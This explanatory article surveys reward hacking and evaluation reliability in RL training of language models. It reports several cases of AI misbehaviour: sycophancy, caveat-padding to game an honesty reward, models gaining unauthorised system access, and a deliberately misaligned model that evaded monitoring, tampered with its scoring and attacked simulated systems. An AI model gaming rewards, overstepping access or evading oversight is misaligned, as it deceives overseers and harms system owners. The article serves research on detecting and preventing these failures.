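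OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the days after the withdrawal, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

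The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI's trials also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is another case of metric interference, with users' ratings as the metric. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published results from a training run without the new reward, so it isn't known how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

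The other case is harmless and easier to trace. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and later models used it even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions. Those responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

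OpenAI then compared RL training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. A small but consistent advantage like this is enough to make a model use such words habitually.

The habit also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, presumably because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. Some of the model's outputs then became supervised training data, which passed the habit on. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then, and it needed an instruction in its coding tool not to mention goblins.

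### Written rubrics and AI judges

A single score doesn't show why an answer was preferred, which is why OpenAI had to search for the cause of the goblins. A rubric makes the reasons explicit by listing weighted criteria for one prompt. A language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common way to turn these verdicts into a reward. The reward is the total weight of the desirable criteria the answer meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the weight of all the criteria.

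Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for listing warning signs and −2 for recommending a drug dose. Totals can range from −2 to 8, so when they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an answer that only advises urgent care earns $(5 + 2)/10 = 0.7$. Developers can use such rewards for medical advice or explanations of research, where no program can check the answer, and they can inspect the verdict on each rubric item separately.

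The judge remains a source of error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. The biases include preferences for long answers, flattery and statements that the answer is correct. Under GRPO, such a bias affects the update only if it raises the scores of some answers in a group more than others.

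Mahmoud and colleagues measured these errors by comparing the training judge with three stronger models. Before RL, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the three on 92% of criteria. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% for medical questions and 76% for science questions. Most of its mistakes gave too much credit. In science, it wrongly accepted a criterion in 19.8% of verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 4.4%.

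They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and looked at the criteria the judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint. The table gives the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

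Part of the rise in wrong credits may occur because random changes of verdict make up more of the new credits as real improvements run out. But the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of its run, when it scored 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion weights showed the same growth in wrong credits as the one with 7 billion.

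The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated. In the other 29%, the answer was merely on the right topic or mentioned a related idea. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

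### Good marks on an incomplete rubric

Even a perfect judge can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same study, judges with the rubric preferred the RL model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%.

The survey traces the gap to the content of the rubrics. Criteria that require a statement to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and the share of them that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The policy could get a higher reward by writing longer answers with more claims, and it lost little when some of those claims were wrong or irrelevant. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, completeness improved, while accuracy, conciseness, relevance and overall quality got worse. Another 8.4% of the weight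 was for safety statements, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a stock disclaimer could satisfy. The judges without a rubric are also language models, so people might not agree with them, but such judges are known to favor long answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the shorter ones.

### Attempts to limit over-optimisation

Bounding a reward prevents a policy from earning an unlimited score by exaggerating one feature, but rubric rewards, which can't exceed 1, still fail. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check its answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. On the training questions, the reward averaged 98% late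 in the run. The policy had drifted towards template-like answers, which can satisfy general criteria such as "well-organized" on every prompt.

Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut earns credit every time. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. A variant drops similar criteria together. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, dropping each criterion independently half the time removes all three only 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they are dropped together. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B.

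| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On the science questions, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have gained 17 points, compared with 7 for the best dropout run late in training. Choosing the highest of many measurements slightly overstates the peak, but not by enough to explain the 10-point difference.

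An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or a cautious estimate as the reward. If only one model overrates an answer, the answer gains less than it would from that model alone. But the ensemble will still favour long answers if all its models learned that preference from the same labellers. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. This includes a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who say in the title that ensembles "do not eliminate" the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before RL begins.

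Fresh human labels address the cause more directly, because labellers can compare the policy's latest outputs and correct the reward model where it has started to fail. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ law also predicts diminishing returns, although its proof assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing how good they are. Comparisons chosen to expose how the policy currently exploits the reward model could therefore help more than the law predicts.

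Early stopping needs a signal other than the training reward, which in all four runs by Mahmoud and colleagues was highest at or near the last checkpoint. Asking three frontier models to check every criterion is expensive, so they devised a measure that uses only the policy. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, and the measure compares the probability the policy gives those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it. The measure correlated with the frontier models' scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them in every run.

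That makes the measure an easy way to detect when a weak judge's rewards have stopped improving the policy, but it can't detect flaws in the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the measure kept improving until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the model from before RL.

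## Verifiers and faulty training tasks

Reward models and AI judges can favour bad answers. A verifier, which is a program that runs tests or compares a final answer with a known solution, has no learned bias toward length or flattery and costs little to run. Developers are therefore building more of their RL around verifiers. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, which helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models. He estimated that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI has a commercial interest in this claim, but the trend fits what developers publish about their own models.

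Each training task needs an environment, which consists of the prompt, any files, tools or simulated websites the model can use, and the program that scores the result. To teach a model to use banking websites, for example, developers have to build almost every path a customer might take. A large run therefore depends on a lot of custom software, and some of it has bugs.

### What a verifier checks

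A verifier that checks only the final answer gives full reward to a mathematics solution with two sign errors that cancel out. It also rewards random guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions a quarter of the time.

A programming verifier runs tests, which cover only the behavior someone thought to test. A user who asks for a bug fix also wants the rest of the program to keep working, and probably wants a change that colleagues can read. A fix can pass every test and still break other parts of the program and be hard to read. In the study by Wen and colleagues, RL with two simple tests produced programs that passed those tests but failed much of the full test set.

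Verifiers make two kinds of error. A false acceptance gives a wrong answer a reward of 1, and a false rejection gives a correct answer a reward of 0. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and $q$ the share of answers in the group that are really correct. If the errors are random, the expected reward of a correct answer minus the expected group average is

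$$(1-a) - \big[q(1-a) + (1-q)\,b\big] = (1-q)(1-a-b)$$

With two correct answers in a group of eight and a perfect verifier, this advantage is 0.75. It falls to 0.60 if the verifier either rejects 20% of correct answers or accepts 20% of wrong ones. When the two error rates sum to one ($a + b = 1$), the verdicts contain no information and the expected advantage is zero. Some models have still improved with random rewards.

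GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the two errors unequal. The table gives the expected GRPO advantage of a correct answer in a group of eight.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Perfect verifier | 20% of correct answers rejected | 20% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.47 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

False acceptances do more damage than false rejections on hard problems because they dilute a small group of accepted answers that would otherwise have large positive advantages. The reverse is true on easy problems because a wrongly rejected answer joins a small group with large negative advantages.

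Random errors like these weaken the training signal, but it still favors correct answers on average as long as $a + b$ is below 1. Systematic errors are worse because a policy can learn to exploit them. For example, a task might ask for a bug fix but include a test that requires a function name the prompt never mentions. The tests then falsely reject every honest fix, all eight rewards are 0, and the task has no effect on training. If one of the eight answers instead makes the tests pass without fixing the bug, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and gives the seven honest answers −0.38 each, so the task rewards only cheating. Dynamic sampling, which had been discarding the task, now keeps it because the results are mixed. If one answer in 100 passes this way, about one group in 13 will contain at least one such answer.

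### Broken tests in coding benchmarks

OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks in 2026 indicate how common such faults are. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives the code and a description of a problem, and its solution must pass tests that the model can't see. Software developers had already screened these problems for unfair tests when OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024.

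OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500-problem benchmark. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, since OpenAI chose the 138 because models often failed them. Auditing failures is also a poor way to find tests that accept incorrect solutions, which are more likely among problems that models seem to solve. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, were broken.

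Both benchmarks are evaluation sets, so a faulty test distorts a model's score without changing its weights. But developers can build training tasks the same way, by taking a past change to a software project and using the tests that came with it as the verifier. The people who wrote those tests knew what the fix looked like, so they had no reason to allow for a different one. Training sets are usually much larger than benchmarks, which leaves less time to check each task. If careful screening left this many faults in a well-known set of 500 problems, an unscreened training set built the same way probably has at least as high a fault rate, though the audits don't measure that rate directly.

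### What Anthropic found in its own environments

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The post attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

The company also described earlier problems in its RL runs. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, Anthropic noticed in February 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, had begun to write comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that supposedly had none. The model had also exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding more warnings and qualifications to its answers, which raised their scores. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the environment before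 it continued training.

The honesty reward is a clear case of metric mismatch. An honest answer expresses doubt only when there is reason for it, but a score that rises with every caveat also rewards unwarranted doubt. Rolling training back three days removed what the model had already learned from this reward, but without the change to the environment, the model would probably have learned it again.

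By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. Warnings needing human attention piled up, and configuration errors appeared faster than staff could fix them. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and rebuilt much of its review process. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that more than 10% of the environments in use had a problem, such as reward hacking, a broken task or a wrong setting. Anthropic fixed and certified these environments before using them again. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some real problems as false alarms.

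The 10% figure includes faults that vary widely in seriousness. A task that no legitimate answer can pass has no effect until a model finds a way to cheat, while an exploitable task can shape behaviour from the first success. The figure is also a share of environments, not training samples, so faulty environments could account for more or less than 10% of the updates.

### A model trained on faulty environments

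In a study published in August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic examined what such tasks can do to a model. They deliberately trained an Opus-class model, from Anthropic's line of large models, on 80 real RL environments where they had either seen reward hacking or judged it possible. They then placed the model in more demanding simulations.

The trained model tried to get around the limits on its simulated environment, interfered with its own scoring, evaded monitoring and attacked simulated systems. ITmedia reports that neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved similarly. The comparison with the earlier version shows that the extra training caused the change. The comparison with the released models is weaker evidence because they differ in other ways too.

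The behaviour spread to graded tasks outside the training set but not to ordinary requests. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model was no worse than the regular one on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it still refused a normal user's request for help with violence. But when a request was presented as a graded task, with a prompt that announced the grading and a clearly visible grader, the model did things it would otherwise refuse to do.

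This is narrower than a 2025 result by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Astral Codex Ten suggests that context may explain the difference. In the 2025 study, a model that wrote insecure code for a stated reason, such as a class on computer security, didn't become generally harmful. A model trained on faulty tasks may similarly learn to cheat only on graded work. Neither study tested this guess.

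The writer Nostalgebraist offers a related explanation, based on everyday use of current models. He suggests that reflexes such as a clickbait style carry over from training to ordinary conversation, while plans that pursue a goal over many steps appear only in the kind of task where they were rewarded. ChatGPT's habit of using the word "goblin" fits the first part of this explanation, since it spread well beyond the personality that was rewarded for it. John Schulman, who led the work on PPO, instead thinks that models distinguish automatic graders, which they can hack, from rubric-based ones, which they can only flatter, and treat human users more like the second kind.

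Qi's team concentrated the worst tasks they could find, so their experiment shows what faulty environments can cause, but not how much they harm a typical run that includes some of them. The boundary at graded tasks is also not very reassuring for agents, because much paid work looks like a graded task. A programming agent, for example, usually has a stated goal and a set of tests that it can see and run.

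Released models still hack rewards, at very different rates. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figure for Astra comes from 25 test scenarios. Faulty training tasks could be one reason for the differences, but the tests measure only the finished models.

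### How training spreads a trait that nobody rewarded

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD) to help developers identify which part of training produced an unwanted behaviour. TSD is a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, including Richard Qi. The team argues that discussion of these pressures has so far relied on qualitative arguments, which measurements would allow people to test. It reports checking the framework in several RL pipelines.

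Working separately at Cambridge, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact formula for how an update changes a trait. Let $s$ be a trait score for an answer, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let $T$ be the average score over the policy's answers. Let $\omega$ be the probability of an answer after the update divided by its probability before. Then

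$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

with both terms averaged over answers from the old policy. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

The second term covers changes in the score of a fixed answer. It is zero for any trait of the text itself, because a flattering answer remains flattering no matter which version of the model wrote it. The first term follows from the definition of $\omega$. The new average is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$, the old one is $\mathbb{E}[s]$, and $\omega$ averages to 1, so the difference is the covariance. Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and an update multiplies their total probability by 1.2. The total probability of the other answers must then be multiplied by 0.95. The covariance is $0.2 \times 1.2 - 0.2 = 0.04$,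 which matches the rise in the share of flattering answers from 20% to 24%.

The formula does not include the reward. A trait becomes more common whenever answers that have it gain probability, even if they gain it for some other reason. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". Redwood Research describes a similar process without a formula. In that account, training favours a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes its own selection, and each pattern's initial likelihood also matters.

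Soubki and colleagues first tested their equation on a policy small enough for exact calculation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that the reward ignored. During GRPO training, the trait became more common when it tended to occur in good answers and rarer when it tended to occur in bad ones, but a trait that no answer has can't spread.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control run had no hints. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question.

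To measure sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues used 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other wrong answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the directly measured change.

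The verifier judged every answer correctly in this experiment, but the prompts were faulty because their hints were too useful. With four options, following a hint that is right half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for guessing, so the task gave the model an incentive to agree with the hint. An audit that checked only for false acceptances and false rejections would have missed this problem.

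The Price equation is true by definition, so comparing it with the measurements tests whether about 2,000 sampled answers per update are enough to estimate its terms, not whether a theory of training is right. The calculation needs the probabilities from after the update, so it can describe a change but can't predict it. To find the cause of a change, a developer would have to work out which tasks or rewards changed $\omega$, for example by comparing runs with and without them. The hint experiment did this by varying one property of the task.

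### Repairing tasks and combining scores

Audits of training tasks have uncovered faults, both at Anthropic and in OpenAI's benchmarks, but it is less clear how much auditing improves the resulting model. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on the original environments and once on the repaired ones. Audits should include tasks that the model passes as well as tasks that it fails, and a task that suddenly goes from no successes to several deserves a closer look. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment throughout RL training and using them to decide whether to continue or change a run. A sudden rise in these signs can show when a faulty task began to affect the model, provided that reviewers don't dismiss it.

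Hidden tests make false acceptances less likely, because a model that can't see the tests has more difficulty writing a program that satisfies only them. They also help to measure false acceptances, as the full test set did in the study by Wen and colleagues. The drawback, as SWE-bench shows, is that a model that can't see the tests can't discover a requirement that the description leaves out. A developer who hides tests therefore has to check that the prompt states everything the tests require.

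A policy penalised for detected cheating can learn to cheat in ways the detector misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative called GRAFT in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor flags an answer as a hack, GRAFT confines the resulting update to a separate set of weights, which developers remove after training. Removing them prevented reward hacks, including some the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. A possible explanation for the effect on undetected hacks is that related hacks share some mechanisms in the network, so the removable weights also absorb the ones the monitor misses. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

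Adding a judge's quality score to the verifier's result can cover some of what the tests miss. A simple rule gives wrong answers 0 and correct ones 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.2 for quality, so that good writing can't compensate for a failed test. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even a small bonus can have a large effect. If all eight answers are correct, four with a bonus of 0.20 and four with 0.18, the standard deviation is only 0.01 and the advantages are +1 and −1. The whole update then depends on the judge's scores, including any bias towards long or flattering answers. Dr. GRPO leaves out this division, which keeps the advantages at +0.01 and −0.01.

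Rosu and Wang (2026) compared simple scores with quality judgements in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours that they had planted through instructions, so the correct result was known. Scoring the auditor on how concerning its findings were led it to manufacture alarming results. A reward of 1 or 0 on models with a planted behaviour did no better, because the auditor learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

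They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, and this reward was harder to exploit. Half of the best run's training batch was calibration training on models with nothing planted in them, to teach the auditor when to report no problem. This auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Rosu and Wang found that calibration training was necessary to keep false alarms rare, even with the better reward.

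## How far reported gains can be trusted

Most papers that introduce a new method report that it scores highest. The lead is often a few percentage points, measured with one or two models from Alibaba's Qwen family on a mathematics test of 30 or 40 questions. Developers have usually tuned their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, and the runs may also differ in computing time or the number of sampled answers. Any of these differences can give a method a higher score even if it is no better.

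Small details of the code can matter more than the choice of method. When Yu and colleagues compared corrections for the training-inference mismatch, their own method, CIS, beat IcePop by 0.6 points on the smallest model. Without the minimum value that keeps CIS from acting on rounding errors, its average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 29.02%, a drop almost ten times its lead. Another team that left out the minimum would conclude that CIS hurts accuracy.

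### Noise on a 30-question test

AIME, which many of these papers use, has 30 questions a year. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/30}$, or about 9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 13 points if the errors are independent, so even a 20-point lead could be due to chance.

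Developers reduce this error by running the test many times and averaging, but that removes only part of it. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving question $i$, and treat the $n$ questions as a random sample from all the questions the organisers could have set. The variance of one score is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n}$$

where $p$ is the average of $p_i$. The first term comes from sampling the answers and shrinks with repetition. The second comes from the choice of questions and doesn't. Suppose the model solves half the questions 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The two terms give standard errors of 7.3 and 5.5 points. Averaging 32 runs reduces the first to 1.3 points but leaves the second at 5.5. When two models answer the same questions, part of the second error cancels, because an easy set helps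 both.

Testing a model repeatedly also doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. A second run with another seed samples different answers, makes different updates and may produce a better or worse model. With 32 evaluations behind each score in the *DAPO* comparison, the eight-point gain from dynamic sampling is well outside the noise from sampling answers, but the one-point gain from weighting tokens equally is not. These evaluations can't show whether a second training run would repeat either gain.

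Picking the best checkpoint by its test score biases the reported score upward. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 7.7 points above the true accuracy on average.

### Seeds, settings and hardware

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. The same model's scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition questions. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests of this size. The published scores for some of the models they examined came from a single evaluation.

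Changing the sampling temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing the top-p limit by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less repeatable scores. A short limit on output length lowered accuracy by cutting answers off. Instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat template, the standard layout that marks who is speaking.

The same model also scored up to 8 points higher on one computing cluster than on another, even after averaging over several seeds. Some of that gap is probably leftover sampling noise. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of 6 points, the best and worst of five identical clusters would typically differ by about 4 points. The rest of the gap probably has the same numerical causes as the training-inference mismatch.

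### Which published gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models on one type of machine with one software package, tuning the sampling settings for each model. They used ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH500. The table shows some of the results, with the starting model for each group in italics.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R1-Distill-1.5B* | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
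| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| *Qwen2.5-Math-7B* | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| *Qwen2.5-7B* | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |

The first group started from a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The Open-RS models, with reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, showed no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues count only DeepScaleR as a robust success in this group. That seems slightly harsh on STILL-3. Its six-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times the standard error from answer sampling, though it gained less than two points on the 2025 questions.

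RL helped much more when it started from a base model. Oat-Zero, which Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, gained 15 points on MATH500. But it scored only 28.0% on AIME 2024 when retested, compared with the 43.3% that Liu and colleagues had reported from one evaluation. The standard deviation between seeds was only 3.1 points, so luck in sampling can't account for the whole gap. The original evaluation always took the most likely token and used its own test software, which probably explains much of the rest.

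Oat-Zero gained almost nothing over its starting model on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret results like this as a sign of overfitting to older tests. The newer questions may also have been too hard, although Open Reasoner Zero rose from 0.0% to 15.7% on them. Because Open Reasoner Zero was allowed much longer answers, comparing the two models doesn't show which explanation is right.

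The study also concludes that supervised training on written reasoning generalises better than RL. Many of its supervised models learned from reasoning written by a much stronger model, so the comparison measures the effect of that model's reasoning as well as the effect of the training method.

Testing several answers per question can show whether a gain comes from solving new questions or from solving the same ones more reliably. DeepScaleR raised the chance of solving an AIME 2024 question in one attempt by 9.0 points, but raised the chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts by only 0.2 points. On that test, RL mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve occasionally.

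### Random rewards that raise scores

Careful averaging doesn't help if the gain is real but unrelated to the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward of 1 if the answer… | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| is correct | 29.1 points |
| matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
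| matches a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| wins a coin flip | 21.4 points |
| contains a boxed result, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

With 500 questions, one score has a standard error of about 2 points, so sampling noise can't explain a gain of 21 points. On Llama and OLMo models, the random and wrong rewards mostly left accuracy flat or lowered it. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods, one that trains on a single example and one that rewards agreement with the majority answer. Both worked on Qwen models and often failed on others. Testing a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math therefore can't show that the reward caused the improvement.

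Part of the gain may come from a poor starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that accompanies this work, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the baselines in several RL papers for this reason, and argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed what a few worked examples in the prompt can achieve without any training.

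### Habits the model already had

Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from spurious rewards to its writing Python code more often. Before RL, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training with spurious rewards, the share with code rose above 90%, reaching 95.6% with the random reward. If both accuracies had stayed the same, the rise from 65% to 95.6% would have increased overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain from random rewards.

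They tested the explanation by changing the habit directly. Starting each answer with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, since that model had no useful coding habit. They also changed the rewards so that any answer containing "python" received no reward. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500, so code is one of several causes.

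### How clipping turns noise into a direction

A coin-flip reward gives every answer an average advantage of zero, so without clipping the average gradient is also zero. Clipping upsets this balance by removing updates that would raise a token's probability once it has risen past the upper limit, while keeping those that would lower it. Below the lower limit, clipping does the opposite.

The upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens, so clipping often pushes their probability back down but can only raise the probability of the most common tokens. According to Shao and colleagues, this asymmetry favours what the model already tends to write. The first version of their paper left the mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

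The experiments support the weaker claim that clipping seems to make the gain from random rewards dependable, though a gain can occur without it. Random rewards reliably raised accuracy with clipping but gave no dependable gain in 650 steps without it. However, two of the three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. The third kept the number of updates the same, but its results varied widely between seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

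*Exploration vs Exploitation* also finds that clipping under random rewards lowers entropy, but reports that lower entropy isn't enough to improve accuracy. Becoming more certain improves a model only if its likely answers are good.

### Test questions seen before

The model may also have seen the test questions during training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each question and checking whether they could write the rest word for word.

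| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, which is hard to explain without contamination, meaning that the test questions were in its earlier training data. The AIME results also suggest why gains on AIME 2024 often failed to appear on AIME 2025.

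Wu and colleagues then needed questions that no model could have memorised. They generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained on 700 of each, keeping 300 for validation. Because the answers are long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, the correct reward gave partial credit. For an output $a$ and a true value $b$, it was

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

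where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This reward produced steady improvement on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable, with at most small gains that faded on the longer problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

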